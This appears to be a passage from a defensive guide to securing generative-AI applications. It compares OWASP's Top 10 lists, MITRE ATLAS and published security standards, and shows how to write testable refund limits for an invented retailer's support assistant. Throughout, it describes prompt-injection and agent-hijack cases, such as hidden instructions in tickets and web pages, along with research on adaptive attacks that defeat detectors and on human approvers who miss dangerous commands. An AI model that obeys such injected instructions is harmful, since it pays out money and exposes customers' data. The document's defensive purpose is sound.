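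A more basic problem is that the explanation fits almost any count of recorded injections. A high count would have justified ranking injection first, but OWASP also justifies that ranking with a low count, which it takes as a sign of strong defence. Testing the explanation properly would require the number of attempts as well as successes, or a comparison between well-defended and badly defended companies, and public incident records seldom contain either.

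The simplest other explanation for the low count is under-reporting. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use, so they are likely to omit an injection into one retailer's own assistant. The retailer has little reason to publicise the attack and may not even know about it, since a successful injection need not set off any alarm. Under-reporting affects every category, but not equally. Many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data whatever the cause, which would raise the count for sensitive information disclosure.

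The classifiers may also have filed injections under other headings, because one incident can fit several entries on the list. Prompt injection is a way in, excessive agency makes it dangerous, and sensitive information disclosure is one of the results. A classifier could reasonably file the Cline route, from an issue title through an agent with a command tool to a software release, under prompt injection, excessive agency or supply chain. Incident reports also tend to describe the damage more clearly than how it began. For example, nobody outside Binance can yet say whether the attackers injected anything into its AI tool.

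OWASP also left 1,075 records, or 14%, unsorted because they lacked detail. If each of the 6,639 sorted incidents had one label and prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower, there were at least eleven categories, averaging at most about 600 incidents each. The unsorted records outnumber that average, so they could have changed the ranking if a large share of them were injections.

Habit also influences the votes. Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first three times running, and earlier lists have taught them to worry about it. Many also work for companies that sell defences. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) advises reading his column on the list with both roles in mind. The votes don't simply repeat the previous edition, though. Excessive agency moved up with support from both voters and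 incidents. Habit seems a likelier explanation for misinformation, which voters left near the bottom while the incident record put it near the top.

Attackers may not need prompt injection very often. The Binance thieves completed most of their attack with a fake job interview, malware and a stolen token.

Under-reporting and misclassification seem at least as likely as the defence effect, because both result from how such records are made. All three would make the count understate the danger. The vote would overstate it if it reflected habit, or if attackers had easier options. The published figures can't show which explanation is right, but a company can learn something more useful by attacking its own system. Khan's test on his own copy of Cline's project would have helped Cline more than any ranking.

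### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes this as a division between the model layer and the execution layer. The lists follow different publication cycles, and OWASP intends companies to use them together, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains.

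The table pairs the entries by subject.

| Agentic list | Closest entry on the LLM list |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
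| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Misinformation, in part |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation, in part |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | None |

The lists overlap heavily, and the boundary between them is less clear than the division into component and actor suggests. Excessive agency is mainly about what agents do, yet it is on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agentic list. The 2026 entry on prompt injection also covers instructions that persist in a system's memory. A standard with a separate chapter for each list would probably contain the same rule about tool permissions twice, in slightly different words, and teams would argue about which version applied.

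The agentic list adds most to the LLM list where several agents work together. In the two-model version of the support assistant, the model that can request refunds relies on a form filled in by the model that reads the ticket, so the application has to check that the form came from that model and contains only permitted values. The agentic list covers this weakness under "Insecure inter-agent communication", and the LLM list has no entry for it.

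### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains an attack catalogue called ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as getting data out of a system. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. A case study breaks an actual attack or a demonstration down into the techniques it used.

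This structure lets an author follow an attack from beginning to end, which a ranked list does not. Someone attacking the support assistant might begin by asking what it can do, which ATLAS calls "Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions". After learning that there is a refund tool, the attacker writes a ticket with a hidden instruction ("LLM Prompt Injection"). The model then requests a refund ("AI Agent Tool Invocation"). Each step is a chance to stop the attack, and the retailer has put its strongest control on the last one.

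MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* reports that MITRE's count had reached 16 tactics, 101 techniques (35 more) and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026.

Much of this growth came from organised efforts to fill the catalogue, so it doesn't mean that attackers invented 35 methods in that time. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits more than 45 new or updated techniques and sub-techniques to a project whose members include Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Verizon Business. The security company Zenity contributed many of the entries on agents. Zenity also publicly backs the OWASP list and sells protection for agents, so the two sources are not quite independent when both give agents more attention.

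Since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity level, which records how strong the evidence is that it works:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team (people hired to attack a system in order to test it) or a similar demonstration has made it work on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

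The level helps an author decide which techniques to address first. A technique that criminals already use generally deserves a control before one that has worked only in a laboratory. But a single incident is enough for the top level, so the level doesn't show how often attackers use a technique. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as "realized", which is compatible with OWASP's low count.

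The lower levels also need careful interpretation because they depend on what people have reported. Attackers may already be using a technique that ATLAS still marks as demonstrated. A company that waits for a technique to reach the top level before defending against it will act only after someone else has been attacked.

ATLAS marks some of its case studies as exercises rather than real attacks, although Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes them as documenting real-world attacks. In one exercise from February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page with hidden instructions could take control of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. MITRE investigated OpenClaw in the same month (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*). A demonstration like HiddenLayer's is good evidence that an attack works, but it doesn't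 show how many people have suffered it. Anyone who counts case studies to estimate how often attacks happen will therefore be partly measuring what researchers chose to test.

The mitigations come closest to requirements, but the company still has to make the decisions. One of them is AI Telemetry Logging, on the grounds that logs can help to identify unsafe prompts. It doesn't specify whether the retailer must log every ticket or only those that lead to refunds, how long it must keep the logs, or who must read them. Two teams could therefore agree with the mitigation and build very different systems.

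ATLAS also omits most ordinary hacking techniques, which ATT&CK covers. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK lists 227 techniques for company systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Most of the Binance theft consisted of such techniques, so a company that checked its AI tool only against ATLAS could miss them.

### Mapping the support assistant

The mapping starts from what could go wrong with the invented assistant, because starting from the public entries and finding a place for each tends to produce a full table whether or not the entries matter. ATLAS lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately, which is useful here because they cross different trust boundaries.

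| What could go wrong | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's ticket instructs the model to pay a refund | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
| A manufacturer's help article contains a hidden instruction | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The fooled model requests refunds on many orders | Excessive agency | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
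| The model looks up a stranger's order and reveals the address | Sensitive information disclosure | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
| A customer gets the model to list its tools and instructions | Hidden context exposure | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| Very long tickets run up the bill for the model | Unbounded consumption | Cost Harvesting |
| The model misreads the rules and refunds a working kettle | Misinformation | None |

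The retailer's table of trust boundaries in the previous section had no controls for two of these rows, the cost of running the model and the exposure of hidden text. An author who compared that table with the OWASP list would have noticed both gaps in a few minutes. Checking an existing analysis for gaps is probably the best use of such a list.

The last row has no ATLAS technique because it involves no attacker. ATLAS records hostile behaviour, so it leaves out accidental errors, which OWASP's incident data suggest are common. It would also leave out a model update that made the assistant easier to trick, unless someone had tampered with the model. The retailer loses $199 whether an attacker tricks the model or the model makes a mistake, and the same daily cap limits the loss in both cases.

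Some controls, such as the rule that refunds go only to the original card, have no obvious source in either document. The author will learn more about those from the retailer's fraud department than from OWASP or MITRE.

The same mapping can help when a company revises its standard. The 2026 OWASP document has an appendix that links its ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and the agentic list, and gives the version of each framework. A company can add a column to this appendix for its own requirements. An empty cell in that column means either that the standard has a gap or that the company has decided the risk doesn't apply, and the company should record which.

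### Rank is not a company's own risk

A rank on the OWASP list is an average over thousands of applications that have little in common, so it can't reflect what one company has already done. The retailer's daily cap already limits the cost of injected refunds. A reply that leaks customers' addresses through image links might go unnoticed for weeks, but the control against it belongs under improper output handling, which is ranked tenth. If the retailer worked down the list in order, it would spend money on injected refunds, its best-protected weakness, and address the more serious leak last.

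The ranking also doesn't measure the gaps between entries, so third place might be almost level with second or far behind it. As Patel's comment about output handling makes clear, an entry can fall from fifth to tenth without attacks becoming rarer or less harmful. The fall is therefore not a good reason for a team to drop its output checks.

Counting covered entries is no better. The entries overlap, so one weak permission can expose a system under several of them. A team can also have a control for all ten entries even though every control is weak. Counting covered techniques in an attack catalogue can mislead in the same way. Sundar's research centre at MITRE published a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques masked gaps in how defenders had implemented their controls. If the retailer's team says it covers prompt injection, it might have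 a tested limit in the payment service or just a sentence in the system prompt asking the model to be careful.

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026. LLM03 used to be supply chain and is now excessive agency. If a requirement cites "LLM03" without a year, one team could check its software suppliers while another checks its agents' permissions.

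OWASP's own landing page for the list was out of date for a while. On 12 August it still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was already available elsewhere on the site (Eric, 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*). The agentic list is also labelled 2026, although OWASP released it in December 2025. The retailer should therefore cite the list, the year and the entry's name together, and keep a copy of the edition it used.

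## Choosing a published set of requirements to start from

The invented retailer now has a drawing of its support assistant, a risk tier and a list of attacks to defend against. It still needs requirements that a development team can pass or fail. Only the retailer can choose its refund limit, but other organisations have already written requirements for most subjects, such as how an agent logs in to other systems and what it records.

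Six published sets of requirements are realistic starting points in late 2026. All are voluntary for a private company unless a contract or law makes them binding.

| Set | Publisher | Size | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 | OWASP | 191 requirements | Statements to verify | First stable version, mid-2026 |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association | 247 control objectives | Objectives, with guidance for each role | Current since June 2026 |
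| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, and ETSI EN 304 223 | UK government; ETSI, a European standards body | 13 principles, divided into provisions | Provisions, with worked examples | Both published |
| SP 800-218A | NIST | Additions to an older list of practices | Recommendations | Final since July 2024 |
| Control overlays for AI systems | NIST | Not settled | Selections from a general catalogue of controls | Drafts only |
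| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | One document | Guidance | Final or close to it |

### OWASP's AISVS

AISVS comes closest to what the retailer needs. Like the older web application standard that OWASP modelled it on, it includes only requirements that somebody can verify. Its 12 chapters cover training data, input checks, model changes, infrastructure, access control, the model supply chain, output, memory, agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common way to connect models to tools), resistance to attack, and monitoring.

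One requirement in the chapter on agents, v1.0-C9.4.3, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or tokens that an agent uses to identify itself to other systems. Rotating them means replacing them, so that a stolen copy stops working. A reviewer can compare the team's schedule with the dates of its last few credentials. But the requirement doesn't set an interval, so the company has to add one. Otherwise, a team that schedules rotation every ten years would pass.

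For each requirement, a companion wiki describes the attacks the requirement defends against, the audit steps and evidence to collect, and the weaknesses of current tools. This guidance may save a reviewer more time than the requirement itself.

The standard became much shorter before its release. In the programme for OWASP's June 2026 conference in Vienna, the entry for a talk by the project's founder, Manico (2026), *OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. Editing also narrowed the rule on credentials. A pre-release draft of one chapter, OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, called for scheduled replacement, replacement at any sign of compromise, and rapid revocation, but the released wording covers only scheduled replacement.

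A requirement with one condition is easier to mark as pass or fail. However, a schedule alone would probably not have protected Cline, whose exposed token stayed active for eight days after Khan published his findings. A company that adopts C9.4.3 should therefore cover revocation elsewhere in its standard.

Each AISVS requirement has one of three assurance levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where sophisticated attackers are expected.

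The retailer can match its low tier to Level 1 and its medium tier to Level 2. The support assistant, in the high tier, is harder to match because it isn't critical infrastructure, but someone who fools it can get money. The retailer therefore applies Level 2 to the whole assistant and adds the Level 3 requirements for the tools that can move money. Under the draft, which put credential rotation at Level 3, an assistant held only to Level 2 could have kept the same credential indefinitely.

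According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on agents also covers spending budgets, isolated tools, kill switches and human approval for high-impact actions. The draft put approval at Level 1 and gave financial transfers as an example. Read literally, that would forbid the retailer's assistant from refunding even $5 without approval. The retailer could define "high-impact" as any refund beyond its existing limits. That is defensible, since the payment service enforces those limits, but the retailer should record this definition as its own interpretation because an outside auditor may read the phrase more strictly.

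OWASP leaves governance and risk assessment out of AISVS on the grounds that NIST, ISO and guides to the EU AI Act already cover governance. A company therefore can't use it to decide who may grant an exception, who signs an attestation or how to assign a risk tier. Many large companies already have such rules in their general security policies and can extend them to AI.

There is little evidence yet on how well AISVS works in practice. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that when the consultancy sends AISVS questions to development teams before they build, the teams find gaps while they can still change the design. Blueinfy sells security services and gives no figures, so we can't tell from its account how large the benefit is. The benefit is plausible, though, because a team can answer "Which tools can this agent call without authorisation?"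 from a design diagram in a few minutes, but changing the answer after launch may mean rebuilding the system.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is broader. It includes everything in the alliance's older matrix for cloud computing, so it also covers data centres, encryption keys, staff laptops and business continuity. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists 18 domains, including a new one for protecting models that has 13 controls. A company that already follows the cloud matrix can add the AI material without starting again.

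The matrix is most useful for dividing duties between companies, because it has separate guidance for model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers, cloud providers and AI customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) defines an application provider as one that builds applications for end users on top of models, and makes it responsible for its own infrastructure and products. The retailer is an application provider, and the company that hosts its model is a model provider. The retailer can't protect the model's weights because it doesn't hold them, but it can ask the host for evidence that it protects them, such as answers to the Alliance's self-assessment questionnaire. When the retailer buys a finished AI product for its staff, it becomes an AI customer.

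The objectives are harder to test than those in AISVS. The first requires an organisation to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" its audit policies, and to review them at least once a year. It gives a reviewer no way to score a company that does only six of those seven things. The work also belongs to the audit department, so the team that builds the support assistant could only report that somebody else has done it.

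Bregkou also compares the matrix with five other documents, recording whether each one covers each of the 247 objectives fully, partly or not at all.

| Other document | Covered fully | Covered partly | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (management of AI) | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
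| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The EU AI Act has no counterpart to 85 of the matrix's objectives, but this count doesn't show how many of the Act's duties are missing from the matrix. A company could therefore meet all 247 objectives and still break the law. The counts also depend heavily on scope. Of the 104 objectives that AIUC-1 lacks, 97 concern ordinary matters such as physical security, which it deliberately leaves to other certifications. Bregkou therefore rates AIUC-1's alignment as high, the same as ISO/IEC 42001's, even though AIUC-1 fully covers less than half as many objectives.

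Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has been fairly stable. It had 243 objectives when it appeared in July 2025, and the Alliance updated it that October. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, added four objectives and changed existing wording. A company that uses the matrix as its base can expect some work about once a year to keep its standard current.

### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

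The British government's voluntary Code of Practice is shorter and easier to read. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to retirement. The government also commissioned a guide to the Code, Sotiropoulos, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which applies each provision to several imagined organisations. One is a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. This report's invented retailer could use much of the same advice, but would need more for refunds.

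The guide gives no method for verifying that an organisation conforms, and explicitly leaves that to standards bodies and the certification industry. Some of the Code's wording is also too loose to test as written. "Regularly", for example, can mean continuously for a high-risk system or once a year for a low-risk one. That range is sensible for a national code covering hospitals, councils and law firms, but a company's own standard should set a fixed interval for each risk tier.

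ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European Standard, which Cyber Compliance Watch lists as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. A company that sells in several European countries will probably find the ETSI version easier to cite in contracts than a British government code. A small company might reasonably use either as the only basis for its own standard, since a few people can read it and act on it without a compliance department.

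### The NIST and ISO documents

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for organisations that produce software, to generative AI. It is for organisations that make models, build systems on them or buy those systems. Most of it concerns how an organisation works, including how it protects training data and model weights. A company can use it to check its development process, but must rewrite the recommendations before a reviewer can apply them to a particular assistant.

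NIST's control overlays may eventually be more specific. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security controls, for a particular kind of system and specifies how to adapt them. A bulletin, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) called the August 2025 concept paper an early blueprint.

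Progress has been slow. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), released for discussion in January 2026, covers predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), so it is of little use for the support assistant. It also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's baseline of general controls for moderate-impact systems, which suppliers to US government agencies often have but a retailer may not. NIST's project page shows no later draft before 20 October 2026, when the agency renamed the project to comply with an order requiring federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays are worth watching, but a company can't base a standard for GenAI systems on them yet.

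ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide, says it helped shape 27090 and calls it "the global AI security standard", while describing the security standard for the EU AI Act as a draft. That suggests 27090 is finished, but a company should check its stage in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract. Even if finished, 27090 is only guidance, so it is more useful for finding omissions in a company's standard than as the standard itself.

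### Duties under EU law

A company can choose which voluntary set of requirements to start from, but its standard has to include any legal duties that apply to the company. The two main EU laws on the security of AI products cover fewer systems than their names suggest.

The AI Act's main cybersecurity rule, Article 15, applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance, including by poisoning training data or models or by designing inputs to cause mistakes. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this rule to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The vendor blog AgenticRail's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* now puts the start of enforcement at December 2027, which matches a delay the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A company should confirm the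 date for its category in the current text of the law.

A retailer's assistant that answers questions about orders and issues refunds is probably not high-risk. It probably would be if the retailer let it decide which customers may buy on credit, so the standard should require teams to reassess a system whenever it gains a new use. Since August 2025, the Act has also required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models, but this duty does not fall on the retailer.

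The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that a manufacturer supplies in the EU. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above €600 million, 2.5% of that turnover.

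As Constantin points out, this law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. So an assistant on the retailer's own website is probably outside it. But a phone app that contains the assistant may count as a product, together with the remote services the app needs to work. The retailer's lawyers have to settle that. Until they do, the standard can require every team to tell the security department within four hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness, which would leave 20 hours for the legal notice.

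The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is more likely to affect the assistant from its first day because the assistant handles names and addresses. The law requires appropriate security for personal data, and the company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after a breach.

Following a voluntary set doesn't prove that a company complies with any of these laws. Under the AI Act, however, companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, are legally presumed to comply. OWASP describes the security standard intended for that role as a draft. The ETSI standard is a European Standard, but that alone does not give companies that follow it the presumption.

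### Taking one set as the base

With the legal duties listed, the company can choose a base and fit the other sets around it:

1. Choose the set whose requirements fit the company's role and need the least rewriting before a reviewer can test them.
2. Remove requirements that can't apply, and write down why.
3. Go through each of the other sets and mark every item as already covered, partly covered or missing.
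4. For each missing item, add a requirement, point to an existing company rule, or record that the company accepts the gap and who decided so.
5. Record the edition of every document used.

The fictional retailer starts from AISVS. The AI Controls Matrix might suit a company that already follows the CSA's cloud matrix better, and SP 800-53 might suit a supplier to US agencies better. The table shows four entries from the retailer's record.

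| Subject | AISVS 1.0 | Other source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of training data | Chapter 1 | AI Controls Matrix, guidance for model providers | Not applicable to the team; ask the model's host for evidence |
| Annual review of audit policy | Outside its scope | AI Controls Matrix, first objective | Point to the company's audit policy |
| Notice of exploited weaknesses | Outside its scope | Cyber Resilience Act | Add the four-hour rule |
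| Size of automatic refunds | No amount | None | Add the $200 limit and $5,000 daily cap |

Free tools can speed up the third step. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. OpenCRE links terms and controls across standards and has a trial version of its AI material online. But a link only shows that two items concern the same subject, so somebody still has to read both and decide whether meeting one would satisfy the other.

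The publishers know that their documents overlap. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) announced a coordinating group whose founders include OWASP, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, which together publish four of the six sets in the first table. Rob T. Lee of SANS said students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. The announcement adds that conflicting guidance leads to real incidents, but in the survey it cites, 27% of organisations linked breaches to skills shortages, not conflicting guidance.

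### The cost of a duplicated requirement

The clearest drawback of adopting several sets whole is repeated work. If the retailer had adopted AISVS, the AI Controls Matrix and SP 800-53 without merging them, it would have had overlapping requirements on replacing credentials. AISVS requires a schedule for replacing agents' credentials. The matrix has a rule, taken from its cloud predecessor, on rotating cryptographic keys. SP 800-53 requires the organisation to set how often it changes passwords, keys and tokens, and to name events that should trigger a change.

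If the retailer has 30 GenAI systems, its teams now give 90 answers when 30 would be enough. At 20 minutes each, the 60 extra answers add 20 hours of work every time the teams attest, for this subject alone. The answers may also disagree. A team that replaces its token every 90 days can truthfully answer yes to the AISVS question, but must answer no to the SP 800-53 question if it did nothing after a suspected leak. A manager who sees one yes and one no can't tell whether the token is safe without reading both requirements.

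The retailer instead keeps a single requirement for rotation, sets the interval at 30 days and lists all three sources beside it. Revocation after a suspected leak is a separate requirement because a team can do either one without the other. When a publisher changes its wording, the retailer can follow the reference to one place in its own standard and decide whether to update it.

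## Writing requirements that developers can meet and reviewers can test

The retailer has taken most of its wording from AISVS but must write its own rules on refunds. "Teams must protect their systems against prompt injection" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify what must not happen. A team whose only measure was a line in the system prompt could honestly sign it, and so could a team that had bought a filter or one whose payment service rejects large refunds. A reviewer couldn't show that any of these teams had failed.

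### From a threat to a requirement

An author can derive a requirement from a threat in six steps. In this example, the threat is a ticket containing an instruction for the fictional retailer's model to pay a refund.

1. Name the outcome to prevent. Here it is a refund that no employee would have approved. Put this way, the requirement also covers the model's honest mistakes and tricks that nobody has thought of yet.
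2. Find the boundary where the company can stop it. On the reference architecture, the last boundary before the money leaves is the one between the application and the payment service. A check there works whatever the model has read.
3. State the condition that must hold at that boundary, in terms a program can check.
4. Choose the evidence, such as a test result or a configuration file, that lets somebody outside the team confirm the condition.
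5. Decide which risk tiers the requirement applies to.
6. Name an owner who can change the control. The assistant's developers can't edit the payment service, so the owner of the refund limit is the head of payments.

The third step needs the most care. An exact-sounding limit of $200 per refund would still let a customer get back all of a $450 order by asking for three refunds of $150. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which tests agents on errands such as shopping, avoids this problem by applying its spending limits to the total charged over a whole task, including fees. The retailer should likewise apply its limit to the total refunded on an order, including delivery charges.

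AWS's documentation gives a similar rule as an example. An account called "refund-agent" may process a refund when the amount is less than $500. AWS's software turns that sentence into Cedar, a language for writing permissions, and a gateway outside the agent checks every request against it. But the rule applies to each request separately, so it leaves the same gap. It would also block a refund of exactly $500, and an author who meant "up to $500" might not notice until a customer complained.

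### Three requirements for the support assistant

The retailer replaces its vague sentence with three requirements:

- REF-1: The payment service must refuse any automatic refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $200, or the day's automatic refunds above $5,000.
- REF-2: The order system must handle each of the assistant's requests under the logged-in customer's permissions, and refuse any order that this customer could not open on the website.
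- REF-3: The payment service must refuse a refund that would bring an order's total above $200 unless an employee has approved that amount for that order.

The table gives the other steps for each one.

| | REF-1 | REF-2 | REF-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to prevent | Many small false refunds add up to a large loss | A customer sees or changes a stranger's order | The model alone decides on a large refund |
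| Boundary | Application to payment service | Application to order system | Application to payment service |
| Evidence | Responses to requests for $200.00, for $200.01 and for a second refund on the same order | Response to a request for one customer's order during another customer's session | Responses to a $250 request with no approval, with approval for a different order, and with approval from the assistant's own account |
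| Tier | High | Medium and high | Any system that can request a payment |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of the order system | Head of customer service |

The reviewer runs these tests without the model, by sending the payment service or the order system the request that a completely deceived model would send and recording the response. Ordinary code gives the same response every time, so one refusal from either system is stronger evidence than a hundred conversations in which the model happened to decline.

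The test in REF-2 comes from AWS and SANS guidance, summarised by Pogorelec, that an agent shouldn't be able to pull up a record if the person it acts for can't do so through the normal application. A reviewer can therefore compare the agent's access with the website's existing permissions. The test doesn't help with the refund itself, because customers can't pay themselves refunds on the website, so the retailer also needs REF-1.

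REF-3 depends on an employee paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test that Anthropic ran, people reviewing the agent's commands stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and refunds are easier to review than computer commands, but people reviewing either probably catch fewer problems as a session goes on.

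The threshold should therefore keep approvals rare. Suppose the retailer pays 120 refunds a day and six of them exceed the limit. An employee who had to approve all 120 would get past the fiftieth well before the end of the day. With only six to approve, the employee has time to read each customer's message and look at the order. The retailer can also occasionally add a false request to the queue and record whether anyone rejects it.

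### Naming a detector or limiting the damage

All three requirements limit what a deceived model can do. The author could instead have required teams to install a detector, a program that tries to recognise injected text and block it. The value of that requirement would depend on whether the detector still works once attackers have studied it. Its appeal is that a detector is easy to buy and a reviewer can quickly see whether it is running.

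Published defences have done badly in that situation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content). The original papers for most of these defences reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its attackers had far more computing power than an ordinary customer. The study therefore shows what determined attackers can achieve, and a company that pays out money has to expect some attackers of that kind.

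All 12 defences tried either to make the model resist attacks or to detect them. A later study, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences, including some that restrict the agent's actions, on five models in simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks. PIGuard, a detector, blocked every attack in a fixed set but let through 28% of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, let through about 8% of both fixed and adapted attacks. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from influencing decisions, let through none.

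Some defences also stop the agent from doing its job. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model that resists more attacks by itself.

| Defence | How it works | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 4.6% | 71.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 1.5% | 73.7% |
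| CaMeL | Separates untrusted text from decisions | 1.8% | 52.6% |

Ma and colleagues warn against giving small differences much weight, so Progent and CaMeL are effectively equal on security here. Comparing Progent with PIGuard is more useful. Progent stopped more attacks and reduced task completion by 3.5 percentage points, compared with almost 30 for PIGuard.

Progent did much worse on a second, more open-ended set of tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. Rules on tool calls seem to reduce task completion only slightly when their author can predict which calls a task needs, but greatly otherwise. A support assistant with a handful of tools should be among the easier cases.

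*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested nine ways of keeping secrets out of a model's replies, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search a reply for a known password but can't tell whether a kettle is really broken, so this result supports automating checks for access tokens and strangers' addresses more than judgements about refunds.

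The evidence that limiting an agent's actions works is weaker than the evidence that detectors fail. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had mostly tested such limits against fixed attacks, as they once had with detectors. In their own trial, the limits set by Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks instead of 45.2% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

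None of these percentages would apply directly to the retailer's refund assistant, where the user may be the attacker. The simulated tasks assume that the user is honest and that the danger comes from documents the agent reads.

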